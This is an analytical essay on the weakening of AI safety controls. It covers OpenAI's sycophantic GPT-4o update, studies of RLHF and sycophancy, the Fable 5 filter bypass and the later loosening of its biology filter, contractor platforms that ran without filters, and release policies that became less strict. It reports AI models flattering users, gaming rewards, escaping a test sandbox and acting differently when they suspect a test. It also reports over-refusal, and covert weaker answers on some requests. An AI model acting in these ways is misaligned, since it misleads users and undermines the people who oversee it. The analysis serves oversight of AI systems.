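The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, partly because users could see the flattery.

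OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, steer the model away from sycophancy and let users choose between personalities. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI gave an early assessment that the combination of changes was to blame. Neither account reports an experiment that removes one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

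In its later account, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, and sometimes invite users to try a model before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Most importantly, it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. This last change addresses the failure better than measuring long-term satisfaction, because people can be satisfied with flattery for a long time.

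### Is approval really to blame?

Training on approval probably encourages sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data released by Anthropic, in which matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a study of 11 models, which took whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases.

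*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are sycophantic, but 40 per cent of its highest-reward tenth are. Selecting from that tenth doubles the rate. If only 10 per cent of that tenth were sycophantic, the same selection would halve the rate. So the effect of approval training depends on which answers the raters reward.

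In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows sycophancy scores before and after preference training. The "before" scores are from the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected examples of good answers.

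| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0% | 60.5 → 63.8% | 50.9 → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8% | 79.6 → 81.8% | 84.8 → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2% | 83.9 → 87.9% | 74.5 → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The models were already sycophantic before this training. Supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect on the self-image test, raising SmolLM3's score from 41.2 to 76.6 per cent. One of the largest later increases, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent on OLMo 3's opinion test, came after a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, so approval can't fully explain the sycophancy.

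Yang and colleagues also looked for an internal pattern in each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In two of the three model families, fine-tuning and preference data had similar average activation, but there was far more fine-tuning data. They treat this as suggestive evidence rather than proof of cause.

This is good evidence against the simple account that preference training creates sycophancy in a model that had none. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's update, because small models trained on fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers may respond differently from a large model trained on live users' ratings. Fine-tuning could also train a model to produce answers people approve of. OpenAI says its fine-tuning examples come from people or existing models, and an existing model may already have been trained to produce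 such answers.

Training a model to have a quality people like can also do damage, even if the training doesn't use their ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to sound warmer increased wrong answers by 7.60 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 10.98 points when the user stated a belief. A company could make that change to improve a product's tone without considering it a change to a safety control.

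### How well do the remedies work?

The usual protection is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It could prevent a decline but did not give better answers for a given amount of movement, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for how much movement the data can support. Neither the penalty nor the rule helps if the starting model is already sycophantic, as Yang's models were, because staying close to it preserves the sycophancy.

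A penalty on average movement can also miss a large change in rare cases. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for dangerous help, and training raises the chance that the model complies from 1 to 99 per cent. The KL divergence on those prompts is about 4.5, but the average over all prompts is only 0.0045. Gao's best-of-*n* tests went up to a KL divergence of about 10. A model could therefore lose almost all its protection against a rare harm while using very little of its KL budget.

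Using an ensemble of several reward models makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one of them. Aouad and colleagues cite research showing that this reduces over-optimisation, including a study in which, according to its title, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles are least useful when the models' errors are correlated. If three reward models learn from raters who enjoy flattery, all three will probably score flattery highly, and then even using the lowest of their scores won't help.

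Using a separate model for each goal seems more promising. When Dai and colleagues asked raters for one overall preference instead of separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, training improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less. But a separate safety signal can still be outweighed. OpenAI also used several reward signals, and by its own account the new ones weakened the influence of the one that had been restraining sycophancy.

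Retraining the reward model on fresh ratings as the system changes can help too. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total movement into *k* rounds adds *βs* ln *k* to the final gold score. Retraining can correct a reward model that no longer predicts the raters' judgments, but more ratings from the same people won't correct their mistakes about what to reward.

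Held-out safety tests, which developers keep out of training, can detect problems that the reward does not reflect, but only if they cover the right behaviour and differ enough from the training data. OpenAI's did not test for sycophancy. Dai and colleagues' test set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks on their own model, and the rate of harmful answers on that set was 2.45 per cent. On Pandit and colleagues' jailbreak prompts, it was 82 per cent. Some of that gap may come from the rival cost model used for scoring. Measuring how much would require independent reviewers to label both systems' answers to prompts that neither team had written.

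## When an AI company loosens a misuse filter, has safety been lost?

Users could see the problem with OpenAI's flattering update in their own chats, but a weakened misuse filter is much harder to notice. Such a filter checks requests to an AI model and the model's answers for signs of danger, and outsiders rarely learn how many dangerous requests get past it. A company that announces its filter now blocks far fewer harmless requests may have built a better filter or just loosened the old one.

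### Telling a better filter from a looser one

In this invented example, a filter blocks 20 per cent of harmless biology questions, and an update reduces this to 3 per cent, a cut of 85 per cent. The scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier examples, with those for harmless questions centred on 0. The table shows three updates that would each produce this cut.

| Filter | Centre of harmful scores | False positives | Misses |
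|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3 | 20% | 1.5% |
| Same filter, higher threshold | 3 | 3% | 13% |
| Somewhat better filter | 3.5 | 3% | 5.3% |
| Much better filter | 4.04 | 3% | 1.5% |

People with harmless questions would notice no difference between the three updates. Raising the threshold alone is relaxation, which moves the filter along its ROC curve and lets through more than eight times as many harmful requests. The much better filter is a refinement, because false positives fall and misses don't rise. The somewhat better filter is a mixture of the two, like Claude Code's auto mode. Pure refinement is demanding here because the distance between the curves must grow by about 1.04, and adding a second stage to auto mode increased it by only about 0.7.

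To tell these updates apart, the company has to compare the miss rates of the old and new filters on the same harmful requests, because with different requests a change in the miss rate might only mean that one set was harder. A simple test is to take 300 harmful requests that the old filter blocked and run them through the new one. If the new filter blocks all 300, the rule of three implies that it misses at most about 1 per cent of the harmful requests the old one caught. The filter with only a higher threshold would let about 35 of the 300 through.

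The definition of "harmful" has to stay the same too. Suppose 500 test requests count as harmful under a company's old rules. New rules reclassify 50 of them as acceptable, and the updated filter passes those 50 and blocks the rest. Its miss rate is zero under the new rules and 10 per cent under the old ones. The company may be right that the 50 are harmless, but the zero miss rate isn't evidence of that.

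### Fable 5's first month

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a small group of trusted partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) noted Anthropic's warning months earlier that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 mainly in its filters. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, a false positive usually meant a weaker answer rather than no answer.

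Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), also from Anthropic, says that the company went further in biology, blocking almost all queries at launch so that people could start using the model for everything else. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback.

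Complaints began within hours. The loudest concerned a different restriction, which Goldman (2026) described the next day in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. When Fable 5 detected requests about building advanced AI, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but the secrecy angered many AI researchers. The company apologised. It kept the restriction but promised to make it visible, and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the filters. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company could tune them over time.

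It then emerged that Amazon researchers had bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

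Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity filter. Anthropic reported that the new filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company did not say how many more. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new filter was clearly better at stopping that technique, but its block rate on one known technique is little evidence of how often it misses others.

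This episode shows that a miss can create considerable pressure, though most misses get much less attention. Skilled outsiders found the miss, a government acted on it, and Anthropic lost its new model for nearly three weeks. The company then accepted more false positives.

Anthropic also disputed how serious this miss was. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for judging such bypasses. The proposed criteria are how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task the technique works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

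Comparing a bypass with existing tools makes sense, because an attacker gains little from an answer available elsewhere. But by this standard, the same bypass will look less serious as other companies release more capable models. If every company judged its filters this way, each could cite the others' models as a reason to loosen its own filters.

### Why refusal rates push towards looser filters

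An over-refusal benchmark measures the share of harmless requests a model refuses when they resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Other benchmarks can measure something similar by accident. Several organisations tried to test Fable 5's abilities at launch and found that its filters blocked their questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected their results, which the table shows beside Anthropic's own figure.

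| Requests | Refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Users' sessions, Anthropic's early data | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because most users rarely ask about biology or security. The average session looks fine even though a biologist finds the model almost unusable, which helps explain why a filter that left 95 per cent of sessions alone could still cause so much frustration.

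Refusals can also sharply lower a model's ranking. On Vals AI's test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th, so the filters must have blocked at least 37 per cent of the questions. The same change in scoring barely lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. A company that wants to sell its model to scientists will therefore feel much more pressure to loosen its filters than you would expect from the overall index.

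None of these rates measures misses, the harmful requests that a filter lets through. A model with no filter would score zero in every row of the table. An over-refusal score is still useful, because wrongful refusals hurt harmless users, but without a miss rate it can't show whether a filter has become more accurate or only looser.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the next version of the model, released on 1 September, shows why both are needed. In standard safety tests, the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Someone who saw only the over-refusal result would think the model had done well. These tests measure the model's own responses, not how well Fable's filters work. Anthropic also found that adding its usual safety instructions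 improved the answers to harmful requests.

### The August loosening

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update to Fable 5's biology filter. In the company's tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products. Flagged requests now went to the newer Opus 5, which still has less biological ability than Fable 5.

Anthropic did more than change the filter's threshold. It rewrote the filter's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, then retrained the filter on new data created from the revised rules. Finally, it checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

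The announcement's text gives no miss rate for either version. The word "generally" could describe every filter in the invented example, including the one that misses 13 per cent of harmful requests. Anthropic says the filter improved because it now distinguishes subtle differences better, which would be refinement, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving through the safety margin towards the dangerous requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a wider margin against cyberattacks so that the filter would miss fewer harmful requests. By the same reasoning, a narrower margin should mean more misses, unless the filter has improved enough to compensate.

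The best reason to think the update did little damage is that the original filter was so strict. Suppose it blocked 95 per cent of harmless biology questions at launch, and an 85 per cent cut brought this down to about 14 per cent. If harmful scores centre on 3 and the filter did not improve, its miss rate would rise from almost zero to 2.7 per cent. Loosening a very strict filter lets through few more harmful requests at first, because hardly any of them score that low.

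However, this calculation assumes that harmful requests look harmful. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, which is a large part of why it wants a margin. If disguised requests had scores centred on 1 instead of 3, the same change would raise the miss rate on them from about 0.4 per cent to 53 per cent. A test made up mostly of plainly harmful requests would show only a small loss, because it would include few disguised ones.

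Anthropic makes a reasonable case for both the strict launch and the later loosening. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. Once Anthropic had a better filter, continuing to block questions about symptoms and lab results would have done little for safety. Useful biology can look dangerous. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

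The company had also said from the start that it planned to narrow the filters, so the change was not an unannounced departure from a setting it had meant to keep. It still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design for general users. For professionals, it is developing trusted access, which gives vetted people a more permissive filter. This is an exemption, but it at least relies on some information about the person, as enrolling known travellers in PreCheck does.

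Some critics thought the restrictions were excessive. In *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Constantin (2026) reported that harmless requests had set off the biology filter and some sessions had stopped mid-task. Even after the update, one user joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained in Goldman's article about obstacles to using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He argued that concentrating these abilities in one company slows science.

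Others worry more about companies relaxing their own rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, because otherwise nobody could risk making them strict in the first place, but argues that the bar for changing them should be much higher, especially when a release is pending. That criticism was about Anthropic's risk thresholds, but it is relevant to this filter because the company wrote the filter's rules, chose the tests and decided that the result was good enough. Thezvi also writes that the UK government's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding ways past Anthropic's filters than the rest of the company's testing programme.

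Anthropic could answer much of this by publishing the filter's miss rate before and after the change, with disguised requests reported separately. People would still have to decide how many extra misses are acceptable in exchange for better medical answers, but they could argue from the same numbers. Anthropic would not have to publish the test requests, and an attacker would learn very little from an overall rate.

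Without those numbers we can't be sure, but the update probably both refined the filter and relaxed it. The retraining and the rewritten rules are good evidence that the filter improved, but an 85 per cent cut is large, and the company has not claimed that misses stayed level. The new filter may still be stricter than those on earlier Claude models, which blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but those models were less capable of helping an attacker. The record of known misuse can't settle the matter either, because Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases only up to August, and at most a few weeks of that period came after the update.

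### Changes in September

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, but that does not guarantee the same safety margin. Anthropic reports that the new model outperforms the old one on most of its tests and leads on most of its life-science benchmarks. If the new model can give an attacker better help, each harmful request the filter misses could do more harm. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological weapon.

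For cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at attacks. It also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5 has. A better filter should allow both a wider margin and fewer false positives.

But the company also changed what the filter covers. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June, Anthropic had given finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request that its filters blocked, and the bypass that led to the suspension had got Fable 5 to find them. Less than three months later, a similar request could count as permitted use. Some of the fall in false positives may therefore come from the change in what the filter covers rather than from a more accurate filter.

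Allowing these requests may well be right. Programmers need to find flaws to fix them, and Anthropic had already shown that weaker models could find the ones in Amazon's report. But letting such a request through used to count as a miss and now counts as correct. To compare the two filters fairly, Anthropic would have to score both under the June rules and then argue separately for the change.

### Eleven months without a filter

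A filter can also fail because some requests never pass through it. On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind in a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. The company first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors test models and rate their answers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

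About 50,000 people had this access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with checks too weak to stop even a "CB-1" threat actor, the company's term for someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a record of what the filters would have caught.

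Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent through these platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the company checked the remaining 62 manually and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

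This is reassuring, but less so if Sonnet 5 tends to miss harmful conversations. If it has a chance *q* of catching each one, independently of the others, it will miss all of *N* real cases with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. At 95 per cent confidence, finding none is therefore consistent with up to four real cases if *q* is one half, and up to 28 if *q* is one tenth. Real misuse could also have passed for red-teaming. Constantin notes that, by Anthropic's own account, a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's conversations could have been among the 378, where requests for dangerous information would look like part of the job.

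Anthropic also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If that is true, the review is much stronger evidence. If an attacker needed 20 conversations and Sonnet 5 had an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each one, it would miss all 20 about 1 per cent of the time. But thezvi doubts the premise, because an attacker might be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve. In that case, the same review would miss the attacker 80 per cent of the time.

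According to the published accounts, the gap was caused by error. They give no indication that anyone turned off the filters to get more work out of the contractors, so the case is not evidence that pressure for speed weakens controls. It wasn't erosion either, because the filters had never run on these platforms.

How long the mistake lasted is more relevant. When Fable 5's restrictions were too strict, users complained within hours. Here the filters were missing entirely, and the mistake took about eleven months to fix. Contractors had no blocked requests to complain about, and the setting had removed the logs that might have alerted staff. thezvi similarly argues that the worrying part is how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect.

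The gap also undermined Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, which had left the contractor platforms out of its scope, according to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*. After finding the gap, the company raised its February rating of the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Its main concern, according to thezvi, was that there might be other similar gaps.

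Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards than intended. These could prevent a similar mistake inside the company, but they might not protect a contractor platform that someone had wrongly marked as internal unless Anthropic also checks that the filters are running there.

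## Does the evidence required for releasing an AI model get weaker over time?

Fable 5 has its filters partly because Anthropic's release policy requires them. A release policy sets out what a company must do before it trains or releases a model with a dangerous ability. Some governments now require AI companies to publish such policies, but the companies still write them and can change them. The evidence standard for a release can therefore fall if a company changes its policy or accepts weaker evidence under the same policy.

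### Four things a company can change

Release policies depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A model that reaches this threshold needs filters and better protection against theft. Simple tests can show that a model is below the threshold, because a model that fails easy biology questions is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. Showing that a model has reached it takes harder evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices.

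Suppose a company's policy covers any model that scores above 60 on a biology exam. The company must protect such a model against theft by outsiders and employees, and can't release it until that protection is ready. The company could loosen this policy by raising the threshold to 80, replacing the exam with the opinions of its own biologists, no longer protecting against theft by employees, or allowing release before the protection is ready. Only replacing the exam changes the evidence about what the model can do, but any of these changes would let the company release the same model with less proof that it is safe.

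The table lists important changes at two companies. Most entries come from the policy's changelog and from a separate log that Anthropic (2026) keeps. The last column is a judgement about how strict each change is, not about how well the company follows its rules.

| Date | Change | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic replaces preset tests with a reasoned case that a model is far enough from each threshold | Evidence | Unclear |
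| Oct 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full assessments instead of three | Evidence | Looser |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research | Threshold | Stricter |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Threshold | Stricter |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Safeguard | Looser |
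| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | Safeguard | Looser |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Consequence | Looser |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic introduces regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Evidence | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for new biological weapons around replacing scarce experts | Threshold | Probably looser |
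| Jul 2026 | Anthropic's AI research threshold excludes acceleration that other factors cancel out | Threshold | Looser |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic declares the AI research threshold met because of what it expects from future models | Evidence | Stricter |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI reports that it now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour | Evidence | Stricter |

The companies loosened the required safeguards and the consequences of failing, but they tightened some rules about evidence and loosened others. Counting the rows would be misleading, because dropping a pledge to pause matters more than changing a testing interval, and a new threshold places no burden on a company until one of its models gets near it.

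### Insiders, rivals and the pledge to pause

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's set of safeguards for models that might help someone make a known biological weapon. Its security standard had never covered "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, Anthropic widened that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It called this a minor revision and argued that attackers were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. Both points are plausible, but Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month, so it narrowed the requirement just as it had to meet it. NASA's waiver for the shuttle's booster joint had similar timing.

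Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, made a much larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the stricter measures on its own.

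Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it released the new version: tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It also pointed out that it could have kept its pledge by defining the higher safeguards weakly enough to meet easily. That would have been worse, because the pledge would have looked intact.

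Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It doesn't promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to release would be strongest, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases beyond these two.

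In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin counts this change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a list of costly choices, including the strict biology filter and a delay to Mythos. Thezvi agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced some of them. The choices are good evidence that Anthropic's current managers will sometimes put safety before revenue. A binding pledge would also restrain managers who weren't inclined to put safety first.

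OpenAI had already made its requirements depend partly on its rivals. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the new version of the company's policy, and *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's unsafe release. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

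Fortune (2025) reported that, under the same update, OpenAI would also consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected that the new sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work. If the policy never set a standard of evidence, it is hard to tell whether the evidence required has become weaker.

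Judging a release against what rivals have already done can be reasonable for each company but bad for everyone. Suppose five companies each create an independent 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year. The total risk is about 4.9 per cent, and if only one company stopped, it would fall only to about 3.9 per cent. If all five continue for that reason, the total stays at 4.9 per cent.

Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals. Comparisons can also raise standards, because Anthropic promises to try hard to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost.

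### When a model passes every test

The companies' best argument for changing the type of evidence is that models now pass many of the old tests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and a dangerous model always passes a certain biology quiz. If a harmless model passes with probability *h*, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*h*).

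When every dangerous model and 5 per cent of harmless models pass the test, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 69 per cent. When every harmless model passes too, the chance stays at 10 per cent. A fail would still rule out danger, but no model fails any more, so researchers call the test saturated.

Anthropic described this problem in biology when it released version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

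The same thing happened with tests of whether AI could automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for this capability, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to the model's system card, which reports its tests, the decision rested mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

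Even if those 16 were a random sample, up to about 17 per cent of similar staff might have disagreed. A bigger problem is that they worked for the same company and might all have made the same mistake. But they had used the model for real research, which a benchmark can't fully imitate. The survey was probably better evidence than a saturated test, but weaker than the old test had been when models could still fail it.

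Besides relying on the survey, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This extra work is sensible when a test is uncertain, because less then depends on the test's result.

However, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated research was very low. The risk could still have been very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

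SiliconANGLE reported that by August, Anthropic still thought it had not reached the AI research threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is.

A test can also lose value when models recognise it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which most tasks could be solved only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.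 Some of the improvement could be limited to situations in which the model suspects a test.

### Less time to test

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, though it had allowed months for earlier ones. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were not discovered until two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

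Suppose testers have a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw within two months, and their daily chance of finding it stays constant. In one week, they would have only about an 8 per cent chance of finding it. To have a 50 per cent chance in a week, they would have to search nearly nine times as fast. Automation might achieve this for flaws that a program can look for, but it would help less with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

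Anthropic has some evidence that automation can improve testing. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to find ways past its biological weapons filters, and compared the results with those of outside researchers who earn rewards for finding such workarounds. In October 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding those researchers, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The company set the goal and judged the result itself, but it had defined the comparison beforehand.

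In 2024, Anthropic completed one set of full assessments three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the frequent deadlines had forced teams to rush. It also found that tests in one area had not been designed to provide the required buffer, which was meant to warn the company before a model reached a dangerous level. The next version of its policy no longer specified the buffer's size, because Anthropic thought the science was too immature to predict it precisely.

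Both reasons are credible, and a late but careful test may be worth more than a rushed one. But each time, Anthropic fell short of a rule and then adopted an easier one. It recognises this danger in its current policy, where it says it will try not to make its safety goals less ambitious just because it couldn't achieve them.

### Moving the threshold as models get close

In March 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Its July 2026 policy replaced this with a threshold that is reached if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. According to the policy, adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

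Dramatic acceleration means two years' normal progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of overall progress, not researchers' productivity. Doubling overall progress is probably harder, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

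The July revision made the threshold even harder to meet. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it again. Progress would look normal and the threshold would not be met, even though the company was moving twice as fast as it would have without AI. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and in this case progress might continue at the normal rate. This makes sense if the danger is speed, but less sense if the danger is depending on AI to do research that people can no longer check.

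Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5. The threshold it had added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially improve the work of moderately resourced state programmes. Under the new version, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace the scarce experts such work needs, so a model could help a team a great deal without meeting it.

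Changing a threshold just before a model reaches it looks suspicious, but that is also when people are most likely to discover that the old wording was vague or covered the wrong danger. As with the change to Fable's cybersecurity filter, judging each new model under both the old and new rules would help to distinguish a justified correction from a weakened standard.

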